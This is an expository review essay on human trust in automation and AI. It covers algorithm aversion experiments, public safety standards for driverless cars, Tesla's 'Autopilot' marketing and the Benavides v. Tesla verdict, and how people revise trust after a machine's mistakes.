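The most serious challenge to the schema comes from *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* (Rieger, Roesler and Manzey, 2022). The researchers expected to confirm the schema and to find it even stronger for AI than for older technology. Across three online experiments, 823 people made ten decisions each with advice from an AI, a conventional decision support system with fixed rules, or an experienced colleague. The researchers told participants that their adviser was more than 90% reliable, whether it was a machine or a person.

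One experiment concerned bank loans. In another, participants estimated how much of the tissue in simulated X-ray scans might be malignant. In the third, they judged whether containers at a chemical plant were safe to store. For half of the participants, the adviser's seventh recommendation was obviously wrong, such as approving a full loan for someone with no job and large debts, or reporting that 8% of a scan looked suspicious when the true figure was 59%.

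Afterwards, participants rated their trust in the adviser from 0 to 100. The averages in the table combine people who had seen an error with people who hadn't.

| Task | Experienced colleague | AI | Decision support system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank loans | 85 | 76 | 78 |
| X-ray scans | 83 | 66 | 70 |
| Chemical containers | 79 | 67 | 67 |

In every task, participants trusted the human more than either machine. Errors generally reduced trust, but not detectably more for machines than for the human. Both results contradict the perfect automation schema, which predicts that people will trust a machine more than a human at first and forgive its errors less.

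Rieger and colleagues pointed out that the human advisers in earlier experiments had not been experts. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2023, *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*) therefore ran another experiment with simulated X-rays, in which they told participants that their adviser was an AI, a human expert or a human novice. Each participant received perfect advice, then advice with failures, then perfect advice again.

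Participants trusted the expert most, the AI less and the novice least, and they ranked the advisers' reliability in the same order. Trust grew at first, fell after the failures and recovered when the advice improved. How much participants forgave did not depend on which adviser had failed.

This ranking may explain the older results. The students in Dzindolet's experiments may have expected more from the machine because they were comparing it with an ordinary person. If they had compared it with a trained military observer, they might have preferred the human. People's opinion of a machine depends on which humans they compare it with, and in most workplaces the machine would replace or assist an expert.

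Rieger, Manzey and colleagues in Berlin call this pattern an "imperfect automation schema" in their paper *Imperfect Automation Schema*. People trust AI less than human experts, but their trust in both falls and slowly recovers in similar ways after a failure. The name slightly overstates the evidence, because participants in the loan experiment trusted the AI less than the experienced colleague but thought it was just as reliable. They seem to have wanted something besides accuracy from an adviser, perhaps responsibility for the advice. On a seven-point scale for taking responsibility for one's actions, they rated the colleague 5.1 and the AI 3.7.

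The 2022 experiments are also a weak test of what people expect in advance. Participants rated their trust only after all ten decisions. Before starting, they had also read that the adviser was more than 90% reliable, which could have lowered the expectations of anyone who believed that computers are never wrong.

The researchers also removed 77 people who had followed the obviously wrong advice exactly. This was sensible, since they couldn't tell whether those people were inattentive or too trusting. But people who accept an absurd recommendation from a computer may be the same people who think computers don't make mistakes. Removing them could hide the schema, particularly if more of them had been working with the machines.

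*Trust in hybrid human‐automated decision‐support* (Kares, 2023) reports similar results in another field. Participants judged decisions about personnel selection and bonuses. They trusted fully automated decisions less than human ones, but trusted a combination of human and machine about as much as a human alone. Some participants saw a shortlist made up mostly of men, a possible sign of bias, and reacted similarly no matter who or what had drawn it up.

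People's preferences also change when they are the ones being judged. Rieger, Roesler and Manzey asked participants whether they would want such an adviser to be the only one assessing them. For loans, willingness averaged 3.7 out of 7 for the AI, 3.9 for the decision support system and 2.8 for the human. All three averages were below the middle of the scale, so participants weren't keen on any sole judge. The researchers suggest that people being assessed care more about avoiding personal bias. So the triage nurse and her patient might disagree about whether they would prefer software or a doctor, even if they agreed about how accurate each was.

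### Underestimating good machines

Experiments often find that people underestimate imperfect machines. If most people thought machines were nearly perfect, they would tend to overestimate them instead. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) summarises research on automation that diagnoses problems, and concludes that people rely on it more as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement warrants. Their reliance therefore falls further short of the ideal as the machine improves.

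*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) also reports that people often underestimate imperfect automation, and suggests that the perfect automation schema may be the reason. On this view, people who expect no errors overreact to the first one and then underrate the machine. This could happen, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because both a very high and a very low opinion of a machine would support it. To test it, researchers need to measure what people expected before the first error.

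The Berlin experiments provide a partial check, because some participants never saw an error. In the loan task, those participants rated their adviser's reliability at 86% on average, although all ten recommendations had been correct. An overreaction to mistakes can't explain that figure. But the estimate isn't unreasonable, because the participants knew only that the adviser was more than 90% reliable and had to judge for themselves whether each recommendation was right.

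On balance, people seem to expect machines to outperform amateurs but not necessarily experts, and few expect perfection. The evidence comes mostly from online workers and students who used unfamiliar aids for a few minutes. Someone who has used a calculator or satellite navigation every day for ten years may have very different expectations of it.

### How safe a driverless car has to be

Franklin and colleagues' results on blame suggested that people can demand more of a machine than they think it will deliver. A passenger might even insist that a driverless car be nearly perfect because she expects it to be dangerous.

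In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked people how safe a car would have to be before they would ride in it. They did not measure blame. In their first study, 1,745 Americans from a nationally representative sample considered either a self-driving taxi or a human taxi driver. Participants answered with a percentage of accidents avoided, where 0% meant as many accidents as the average driver has and 100% meant none.

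Only 11% of people would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. More were willing when the car was safer, but even at 75% and 90% safer than average, people were less willing to ride with a machine than with an equally safe human. Shariff and colleagues attribute this difference to algorithm aversion, which Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues had demonstrated with forecasts of students' performance.

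The participants also had a high opinion of their own driving. The median participant thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as he or she did. People who rated themselves as safer demanded more from the car, which is sensible if they are right, since handing over to a worse driver would make them less safe.

Most drivers can be safer than average. Imagine ten drivers. Over many years, nine of them have one crash each, and the tenth, who drives drunk, has 11. The average is two crashes, so each of the nine is 50% safer than average. A car that was 10% safer than average would have 1.8 crashes, nearly twice as many as each of the nine. It would benefit the public if it replaced the drunk driver, but the other nine would be right to refuse it.

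Shariff and colleagues' second study, with 896 people, avoided this complication by asking about rank. The median participant claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers. Only half of all drivers can be safer than the median driver, so many participants must have been wrong. The question about the car was less clear. It asked what percentage of drivers the car would have to be safer than, but its example was a car "50% safer" than the average human, which is a different quantity.

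In the third study, the researchers told about half of 1,925 online participants that most people overrate themselves, using driving as one example. Those participants lowered their own rank from 73 to 61 on average and demanded less from a human taxi driver, but their demands of a self-driving car didn't change detectably. Overconfidence may therefore explain part of what people want from human drivers, but something else seems to keep the standard for machines high, possibly the lack of control, the novelty of the technology or distrust.

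People held self-driving cars to a high standard, but not one close to perfection. In the third study, participants on average wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, a standard that about a fifth of human drivers meet. They wanted a human taxi driver to be safer than 68%. A minority demanded very little of the machine. In the second study, 19 people said they would ride in a self-driving car that ranked among the very worst drivers, while only one would ride with a human driver that bad.

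High demands could still lead to avoidable deaths. Shariff and colleagues cite an estimate from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, that introducing self-driving cars when they are 10% safer than the average driver, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. That estimate depends on people using the cars. The answers date from a time when almost nobody could take a driverless taxi, and people may be less demanding once their neighbours use them.

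### A good average record

At least one company's driverless taxis are now well past the 10% mark. Waymo, which runs them in several American cities, reports that its cars' rate of injury crashes is roughly 80% lower than that of human drivers. On the scale from Shariff and colleagues' first study, that would satisfy a passenger who demanded a 75% improvement but not one who demanded 90%, although their question covered all accidents, not only those with injuries.

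Waymo gives hundreds of thousands of rides a week, so many people find the cars safe enough. But that figure excludes people who would never get into a driverless car, and we can't tell from it whether the passengers studied the crash data or simply wanted a taxi.

Suppose several driverless taxis enter a stretch of freeway closed for construction. Nobody is hurt, but the state bars the company's cars from all freeways.

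The ban would be a response to particular conduct, and would not by itself show that the state expects too much of a machine that is already much safer than human drivers. Police would also stop a human who tried to drive around a roadblock, however few crashes that person had been in. The average crash rate is weak evidence of how a car behaves in a rare situation such as a closed freeway, where a mistake could kill road workers.

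Shared software is also a reason to treat machines differently, even without expecting them to be perfect. A weakness in one Waymo car is probably present in the rest and will remain until engineers correct it, whereas one taxi driver ignoring a closure doesn't make other drivers more likely to do the same. To show that the state was holding the machines to a harsher standard, we would need to know how it treats a company whose human drivers repeatedly enter closed roads and whose managers can't yet promise that the drivers will stop.

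## What do product names and marketing do to expectations and blame?

Unlike a passenger in a driverless taxi, someone using driver assistance has to keep judging how closely to watch the car. Engineers call a system Level 2 if it steers and controls speed at the same time while the driver supervises. How well drivers supervise depends on what they expect the system to handle, and new owners get some of those expectations from its name and advertising.

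### What drivers read into a name

In *What's in a name?*, Teoh (2020) examined the effect of names alone. In a nationally representative telephone survey, 2,005 drivers each heard two of five names for Level 2 systems then on sale: Autopilot, Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPilot Assist. They said which activities they thought would be safe while using each system. The interviewers didn't mention the carmakers or explain what the systems could do.

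In a survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), drivers were more likely to think every activity was safe with Autopilot than with systems under other names. *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (IIHS, 2019) reports that 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using Autopilot, compared with 33% or less for each of the other names. Six per cent thought they could safely take a nap with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the others.

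Yet Super Cruise was the only one of the five that let drivers take their hands off the wheel, because it used a camera to check where they were looking. The names therefore gave people a poor idea of what each system allowed.

Some respondents had probably heard of Autopilot in news stories about Tesla, so the brand's reputation may explain part of the difference. Few had driven a car with a Level 2 system. The survey also measured beliefs about safety, not trust, blame or behaviour, and people who say a nap would be safe may still not take one.

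### What owners learn from driving

Owners can also learn from the car itself what to expect. In *Trust and risky technologies*, Koskinen, Lyyra and colleagues (2019) studied what Tesla owners wrote about trust and fault in forum discussions where they described Autopilot behaving differently than they had expected.

Some owners blamed the driver, arguing that the manual and on-screen warnings described the system's limits and that everyone knew the software was still a test version. Others blamed unreliable features and Tesla's optimistic marketing. Some also said that Autopilot works well most of the time, so people learn to trust it too much. If they are right, a more modest name would not remove the expectation gap.

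Owners who had been through similar incidents also differed in how much they trusted the system afterwards. In an article for the London School of Economics, the researchers describe three groups. The first had learned where Autopilot tended to fail and felt confident using it. The second kept using it but found it stressful. The third had switched off some or all of it, and some of them regretted buying it. The researchers think the difference depended on how much control owners felt they had.

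People who post about their cars online are not typical owners, and the researchers chose which discussions to study. We also can't tell whether the owners who lost trust were the ones who believed the marketing. Experience doesn't always correct a first impression. In the AAA Foundation's *Impact of information on consumer understanding of a partially automated driving system*, 90 drivers received brief training on a real system with an invented name, and many differences in their understanding and confidence remained after they drove the car.

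### California's ruling on Tesla's names

The California Department of Motor Vehicles licenses carmakers and dealers, so it can act against misleading advertising without waiting for a crash. In December 2025, it found that Tesla had broken state law by using the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" for features that cannot drive a car without supervision. The department's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) also quotes Tesla's claim that the system could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

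An administrative law judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The California DMV put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would begin. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". By 17 February 2026, it had also stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and so avoided suspension, according to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

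Tesla is still contesting the ruling. Petrow-Cohen (2026), in *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators*, reports that the company sued the department that same month, arguing that nobody could buy or use these features without repeatedly seeing warnings that they don't make the car autonomous. That is a reasonable point about buyers who read the warnings, but a warning that contradicts the product's name has to overcome an impression the company created.

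Two weeks before the California ruling, a federal appeals court rejected a lawsuit by investors over Tesla's marketing of its self-driving features. According to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025), the judges thought Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had claimed only that drivers are safer with the technology than without it. Drivers might look away from the road if they were told that the car drives better than people do, but the claim the judges described gives them no reason to. The two decisions are compatible because the appeal was about what investors could prove, while the California ruling was about advertising to car buyers.

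### The crash in Key Largo

Neither decision settled who was to blame for a crash. A Florida jury had to decide that in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on along a dark two-lane road in Key Largo. The system limited the car to 45 miles per hour there, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. About a minute before he crashed, the car displayed a message that its cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it.

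McGee then dropped his phone and reached down for it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. It did not warn of them or apply the emergency brakes. The Tesla ran the stop sign and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died. Her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

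"I wasn't looking," McGee told the emergency operator. He later agreed that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. He said he had known that the car was not self-driving and that stopping at signs was his job, but he had expected Autopilot to stop for a parked car. "I trusted the technology too much," he testified (Condon, 2025, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*). He therefore understood the system's limits at stop signs but overestimated its ability to stop for obstacles.

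In the three months McGee had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattentive driving. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and continuing with Autopilot on. The lockouts helped both sides in court, because they showed that McGee had ignored many warnings and that Tesla's system had recorded his misuse but let him carry on.

### How marketing became evidence

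The victims' side could cite many bold claims. Tesla had said in a commercial that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. In 2016, Musk said that the car's radar would detect any dense object ahead, even "an alien spaceship", and that the car would brake for it. In 2017, he predicted that owners would be able to sleep in their moving cars in about two years.

But there was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial or heard any of Musk's claims. McGee said that Musk had not influenced his decision to buy the car, though he had probably watched videos about it, including one of people driving hands-free. Stempel (2025) reports in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* that, before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed a claim that Tesla had negligently misrepresented the car. She let the jury consider whether the design was defective and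 whether Tesla had failed to warn drivers properly.

The marketing still mattered because, under Florida's consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it as intended or in a foreseeable way. (A second test is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger.) Advertising can show what ordinary consumers expect, even if a particular driver never saw it. Mary Cummings, a safety expert for the victims, relied on Tesla's public statements to argue that a reasonable buyer would have expected the car to avoid the crash or at least warn the driver.

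The consumer-expectations test effectively makes a product's failure to meet consumers' expectations a reason for liability. In principle, a car that passes the test under a modest name could fail it under a name that leads consumers to expect more.

The evidence on what consumers expected was thin. Cummings conceded that she had no study showing that the word "Autopilot" confused users. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself. That is enough people to cause crashes, but it doesn't prove that the ordinary consumer thought so. McGee didn't think the car could drive itself, but his mistake about parked cars was still dangerous. Years after the crash, American safety regulators concluded that the name was misleading and could lead drivers to trust the system too much.

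### The verdict and the damages

In August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. McGee had already settled with the victims, while Tesla had refused an offer to settle for $60 million.

The jury valued the harm at $129 million, and Tesla's 33% share was about $42.6 million. According to Insurance Journal, $19.5 million of this was for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

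The jury put 33% of the fault on Tesla and the rest on McGee, but punitive damages make up more than four-fifths of the money Tesla was ordered to pay. Those damages are a better sign than the 33% of how seriously the jury took Tesla's conduct.

### A reckless driver or an invitation to look away?

In its request for a new trial, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash. It said he was speeding, with one hand on the wheel and his foot on the accelerator, and that no car sold in 2019 would have stopped under those conditions. It also said it had warned him that he was responsible for the car. Tesla argued that Musk's remarks about future technology had nothing to do with the crash and had prejudiced the jury, and that companies will stop introducing safety features if they have to pay whenever a reckless driver overrides one.

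The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had made this kind of recklessness more likely. According to the manual, Autopilot's steering was only for highways and other limited-access roads, but Tesla let drivers use it on roads like the one in Key Largo. The system checked whether drivers' hands were on the wheel, but drivers can hold the wheel without looking at the road. The lawyers also said that the name "Autopilot" encouraged people to rely on the system too much, while other carmakers used more cautious terms such as "driver assist".

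Tesla's strongest argument is that Autopilot may not have caused the crash. People dropped phones and ran stop signs long before it existed, and the victims' experts conceded that McGee might have crashed without it. Nobody can show that he would have watched the road if the system had had a different name. His testimony that he trusted the car too much supports the victims' case, but it also makes his own behaviour look a little less reckless.

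Tesla is less convincing when it argues that ordinary consumers could not have expected a car to do what no car could do. Most buyers don't know the limits of current engineering, and they learn about a new product partly from the company selling it. If the company's chief executive says the car will brake for an alien spaceship, a buyer can reasonably expect it to brake for a parked Chevrolet. That expectation is less reasonable when the driver is pressing the accelerator, especially after a message that the cruise control won't brake.

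The jury did not have to choose between these accounts. A driver can behave recklessly, and a company can make that recklessness more likely.

### The appeal

In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

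Business groups also supported Tesla. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) warns of hindsight bias, the tendency to judge a past decision by what people have learned since. Florida law requires jurors to judge a car by the technology available when it was made. A juror in 2025 who was used to cars with driver-facing cameras could easily forget that few cars had them in 2019.

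Tesla may owe less even if the finding of fault is upheld on appeal. Florida generally limits punitive damages to three times the compensation. Judge Bloom calculated the limit from the full $129 million, which puts it at $387 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that only Tesla's share of about $42.6 million should count, which would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million and Tesla's total to about $170 million. Its page on the case, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), last updated in July 2026, lists the appeal as pending.

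### What one verdict can show about expectations

Awad and colleagues worried that juries might let carmakers off when a human driver also made a mistake. This verdict shows that a jury can put substantial blame on the carmaker even when the driver admits fault. We can't tell from it how often juries will do so, or how much of Tesla's 33% share of the blame came from its marketing.

Besides the marketing, the jurors heard about weak driver monitoring, other Autopilot crashes, and crash data that Tesla had failed to hand over, which the company said was a mistake. Any of these could have made them angry. To isolate the effect of the name, researchers would have to present the same crash to many juries and call the system "Autopilot" for only half of them.

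The victims were also bystanders who had done nothing wrong. In most fatal Autopilot crashes, the driver is the one who dies, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*. In most American states, a driver who was 67% at fault would have received nothing. The school's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes an earlier trial in which the jury did not blame Tesla at all for a fatal crash where the driver had been drinking.

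Tesla has settled many similar lawsuits, so the few that reach a jury may not be typical. One settled case could have tested the role of marketing more directly. In 2023, a Model S with Autopilot on hit a fire engine in California, killing the driver and seriously injuring his brother. A judge let claims go forward that the name "Autopilot" and Musk's statements had misled consumers, but Tesla settled in September 2026, before a jury could hear them, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026).

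### Misuse first, blame later

Inflated claims may affect drivers long before they affect the company. Merritt's survey suggested that people who expect more of a system may watch it less. If a driver looks away for ten seconds and nothing happens, looking away starts to seem safe. Meanwhile, the company gains customers and isn't blamed, because there hasn't been a crash.

After a crash, the same claims can become evidence that the company encouraged the misuse or should have foreseen it. But the verdict in the Key Largo case came more than six years after the crash, and Tesla could keep selling cars under the Autopilot name in the meantime.

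The company may also escape blame. In the forum posts, some owners treat the warnings in the manual as a reason to blame the driver, whatever the company advertised. A company can therefore attract customers with bold advertising and defend itself with thorough warnings. In Florida, that defence may have helped to keep Tesla's share of the fault to a third, but it did not prevent the $200 million in punitive damages.

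## Do high expectations make the reaction to failure worse?

Bold advertising wins customers and encourages some of them to misuse a product. Many researchers believe it also makes people react worse when a machine fails, because they expected more of it. Judee Burgoon's expectancy violations theory offers one reason to think so. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) explains that, under this theory, people give more weight to events that depart from their expectations than to routine ones. They should therefore react worse to a failure they didn't expect than to one they did.

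To test this, researchers would need to give people different expectations of the same machine, show everyone the same failure and compare the reactions. Very few have done so. Most studies compare a machine's failure with a human's and assume participants expected more of the machine. Participants in the Berlin experiments ranked a human expert above the AI, which casts doubt on that assumption.

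### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the best-known evidence on trust. Across five studies, 2,367 people chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. In three studies, participants played admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done, using facts such as test scores, interview quality and work experience. In the other two, they guessed where American states ranked by number of departing airline passengers.

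Four of the studies randomly varied what participants saw before they bet any money. Some saw the model's forecasts next to the correct answers, some saw a human's forecasts, some saw both, and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or the human's. The human was usually the participant, but in one study it was someone else.

The model forecast more accurately than the humans in every study. Human forecasts had 15% to 29% more error for the students and 90% to 97% more for the airline passengers. Even so, people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't. Among those who had seen both the model's results and the human results, 83% had seen the model outperform the human.

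Seeing the model's results lowered confidence in it by 0.71 and 0.55 standard deviations in two studies with students, and by 0.22 and 0.45 in two with airline passengers. (Psychologists usually call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.) Seeing the human's results reliably lowered confidence in the human in only one of these four studies. The correlation between having seen both forecasters and betting against the model also varied, from 0.12 to 0.38. Among people who had seen the model outperform the human, the correlation was weaker, and in one airline study it could have been due to chance.

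The humans in these studies made larger mistakes than the model, so participants weren't reacting to identical errors. According to *To err is human, not algorithmic* (Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova, 2021), Prahl and Van Swol (2017) removed that difference. Prahl and Van Swol's participants made 14 forecasts about hospital operations with advice from either a computer or a person. The advice was good until the sixth forecast, when everyone received bad advice. Participants then reduced their reliance on the computer's advice more than on the person's.

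Not every study has found this result. Rieger and colleagues also gave all participants the same bad advice, but trust in machines fell no further than trust in an experienced colleague.

### What the participants had expected

Dietvorst and colleagues varied what people saw but not what they expected, so their main result can't show that high expectations caused the loss of confidence. They did, however, ask some participants about their expectations.

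In the larger airline study, people who had seen no forecasts expected too much of the model, but they overestimated themselves by a larger factor. They thought the model would rank 30.4 of the 50 states exactly right, about five times the 6.0 it got right. They thought they would get 16.7 right themselves, more than seven times the 2.2 that humans managed.

Experience halved both estimates. People who had seen the model's results expected 15.2 perfect forecasts from it, and people who had seen their own expected 8.4 from themselves. But only confidence in the model fell reliably. If disappointment fully explained the loss of confidence, confidence in the human should have fallen too.

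In the smaller airline study, participants rated the model's performance against their expectations, from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better). Those who had watched it gave average ratings of 2.99 and 3.11, so on the whole it did about as well as they expected. But they answered at the end of the experiment and may have forgotten what they expected at the start.

Some of the lost confidence was also justified. In the first student study, people who had seen no forecasts thought 47% of the model's predictions would fall within five percentile points of the truth. People who had watched the model said 28%, which was closer to the actual figure of about 18%. But they were wrong to bet on a human, whose predictions came that close only 14% of the time.

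One possible reason for this mistake is that participants thought humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. In Weiner's terms, they saw the model's errors as having a stable cause. Someone who believes this has a reason to forgive a human and give up on a machine, even if they never expected the machine to be perfect.

People may also want some control over the result. To test this, the same three researchers let participants adjust an imperfect algorithm's forecasts in a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. Participants became considerably more willing to use the algorithm, even when they could make only very small changes. Such small changes can't make a flawed algorithm perfect, so a demand for perfection doesn't easily explain this result.

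At work, people may avoid an algorithm because of how using it makes them look. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) presents an economic model in which a worker forecasts either better or worse than the algorithm, and only the worker knows which. If everyone used the algorithm efficiently, only the better workers would override it, so overriding it would look like a sign of skill. A less skilled worker could then want to override it to impress the boss, even while trusting it completely. This can't explain the choices in Dietvorst's experiments, because the participants had no boss to impress, but it is a reason not to treat every rejected recommendation at work as a loss of trust.

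### One mistake and two kinds of belief

The kind of belief behind someone's expectations may matter more than how high those expectations are. Suppose a nurse thinks there is a 90% chance that the triage software is perfect and a 10% chance that it is right only half the time. Her colleague is certain that a senior doctor is right 95% of the time.

Both expect the same accuracy. The nurse expects 95%, which is 90% of 100 plus 10% of 50. Now the software and the doctor each make one mistake.

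After the mistake, the nurse can no longer believe that the software is perfect. The only other possibility she had allowed for was that it is right half the time, so her expectation drops from 95% to 50%. Her colleague already knew that the doctor was wrong about one patient in 20, and still expects 95%. Neither has made an error in reasoning. They started with equally high expectations, but the nurse's was based on a belief that a single mistake could disprove.

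Someone with even higher expectations might not react at all. A third nurse who is certain that the software is right 99% of the time will still think so after one mistake. Among people who think like the first nurse, higher expectations do cause a bigger drop. If she had given the software only a 50% chance of being perfect, she would have expected 75% accuracy, and her estimate would have fallen by 25 points instead of 45. But it would still have ended up at 50%.

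This may be why Huber and colleagues found that trust fell further among people who thought of machines as either working or broken, but not among people who expected a lot. It also suggests that a company could promise high accuracy without risking a collapse in trust by saying its machine is "right 99 times in 100", which leaves room for a mistake, instead of "never wrong".

### Mistakes after a long record

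The first nurse's belief is too simple to be realistic. Once she had ruled out perfection, she would keep expecting 50% accuracy even if the software then got 1,000 patients right in a row. Most people presumably allow for an accuracy between 50% and 100%.

Suppose instead that she gives the software an 85% chance of being perfect, a 5% chance of being right 95% of the time, and a 10% chance of being right half the time. She still expects about 95% accuracy at the start. The table shows how her reaction to the first mistake depends on the number of correct recommendations she has seen before it.

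| Correct recommendations before the first mistake | Accuracy she expects just before it | Accuracy she expects just after it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 52% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 75% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 94% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 95% |

A clinician expects the most from the software after 20 correct recommendations, but a mistake at that point also damages her trust the least. A system that is right only half the time would almost never get 20 patients right in a row, so she concludes that this one is very good but imperfect. If the first recommendation is wrong, she has no earlier successes to weigh against it and concludes that the software is probably bad.

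People who use a machine every day may therefore react differently from people who meet one in an experiment. Lin's *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion* examined 221,000 decisions by patients about how much insulin to take. Patients could use a dose recommended by an algorithm or rely on their own judgment. They used the algorithm less after it made a mistake, but this decrease was smaller than the increase after they made a mistake themselves. Dietvorst's results would suggest the opposite.

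Lin then ran a laboratory experiment that produced both patterns. People's reactions to mistakes favoured the human when they made a single decision, as in Dietvorst's studies, but favoured the algorithm when they decided repeatedly. Perhaps repeated use gives people the kind of record that the nurse has after 20 patients. It also makes each decision less final, since someone who gives the algorithm another chance can drop it next time.

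The insulin data are useful because they come from real decisions that affected patients' health. But nobody assigned the mistakes at random, and the patients' own mistakes may have been larger than the algorithm's. The patients may also have been unusually comfortable with algorithms. These results concern reliance, so a patient could have been furious with the algorithm and still kept using it.

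Experienced chatbot users also report mixed reactions. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about plausible but false statements from chatbots. Nearly four in five used chatbots at least once a week. 49% said such errors had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss.

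Some of the people who lost trust seem to have reacted as the first nurse did. Two apparently hadn't known about these errors until they saw an example in the survey. One wrote that it cast doubt on "every answer AI has ever given me", and the other considered giving up ChatGPT. Another participant had once believed "almost naively" that the chatbot would probably answer every question correctly. Other participants had learned to trust it more for some purposes than others. One trusted it completely when "it's ok to be wrong" but only 70% to 80% when the answer had to be right.

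The 49% whose trust didn't change may include people who had never encountered such an error, since only 68% said they had. Participants also reported the change in their trust from memory, and few people can accurately remember how much they trusted a chatbot a year ago.

### Obvious mistakes and easy tasks

People learn more about a machine from some mistakes than from others. If the triage software wrongly sends a patient with vague back pain to the waiting room, the nurse may think a doctor could have done the same. If it sends a patient who has stopped breathing there, she will wonder whether it works at all.

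In *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman report four experiments on errors that even people with little expertise confidently recognise. Participants avoided a forecasting model more after an obvious mistake than after an equally large one that was harder to spot. The same happened with a chatbot-style language model that made mistakes in reasoning. In both experiments, participants avoided another person who made an obvious mistake much as they avoided the machine.

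A further experiment, a direct replication of an influential earlier study, suggested that obvious mistakes had contributed to the algorithm aversion there too. If so, some of what looks like intolerance of machines in particular is how people react to anyone who makes an obvious mistake. This reaction may still affect machines more in practice, because AI systems sometimes fail at things that people find easy.

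In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether such failures put people off. Their 577 American participants watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, knowing they would earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

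Participants bid an average of 27 cents for the AI after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Those who had seen failures on easy diagrams bid 23 cents, compared with 25 for those who had seen failures on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. However, people's general opinion of how useful AI was to them fell slightly more after failures on easy diagrams.

These results don't contradict those of Müller-Trede and colleagues, because the two teams varied different things. Participants in the diagram experiment saw whether each attempt had succeeded, so they could recognise a failure on a hard diagram as easily as one on an easy diagram.

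The bids also show little sign of overreaction. For someone who expects to succeed as often as the tool did in the demonstration, the chance to use it is worth 45 cents after one failure in ten and 25 cents after five in ten. Bids dropped by only six cents, less than the 20-cent drop in value. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so doubts about their own ability may have kept all the bids low.

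But every participant had seen at least one failure. If people lose most of their trust after the first mistake, as the first nurse did, all the groups had lost it before the bidding began. A group that saw ten successes would have helped settle this.

### When an algorithm is the usual choice

People may also judge a machine harshly because it is replacing something familiar. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) tested this in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, which reports two studies with 1,199 participants in total. In the first study's scenario, a state commission was reviewing how colleges chose their students. Some participants read that a human admissions officer had done the job at one college for ten years, that about 85% of colleges used human officers, and that colleges depended on them. Others read the same about an algorithm.

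Participants then learned that either the human officer or the algorithm had failed a test of picking out former students who had never graduated, missing 16 of 30. The second study used the same design, but the task was checking loudspeakers, and the human or algorithm missed 12 of 30 faulty ones.

When humans were the usual choice, participants judged the algorithm's mistakes more severely than a human's. On a six-point scale combining seriousness and concern, the gap was 0.78 points for admissions and 0.69 for loudspeakers. When algorithms were the usual choice, the gap shrank to 0.31 and 0.23.

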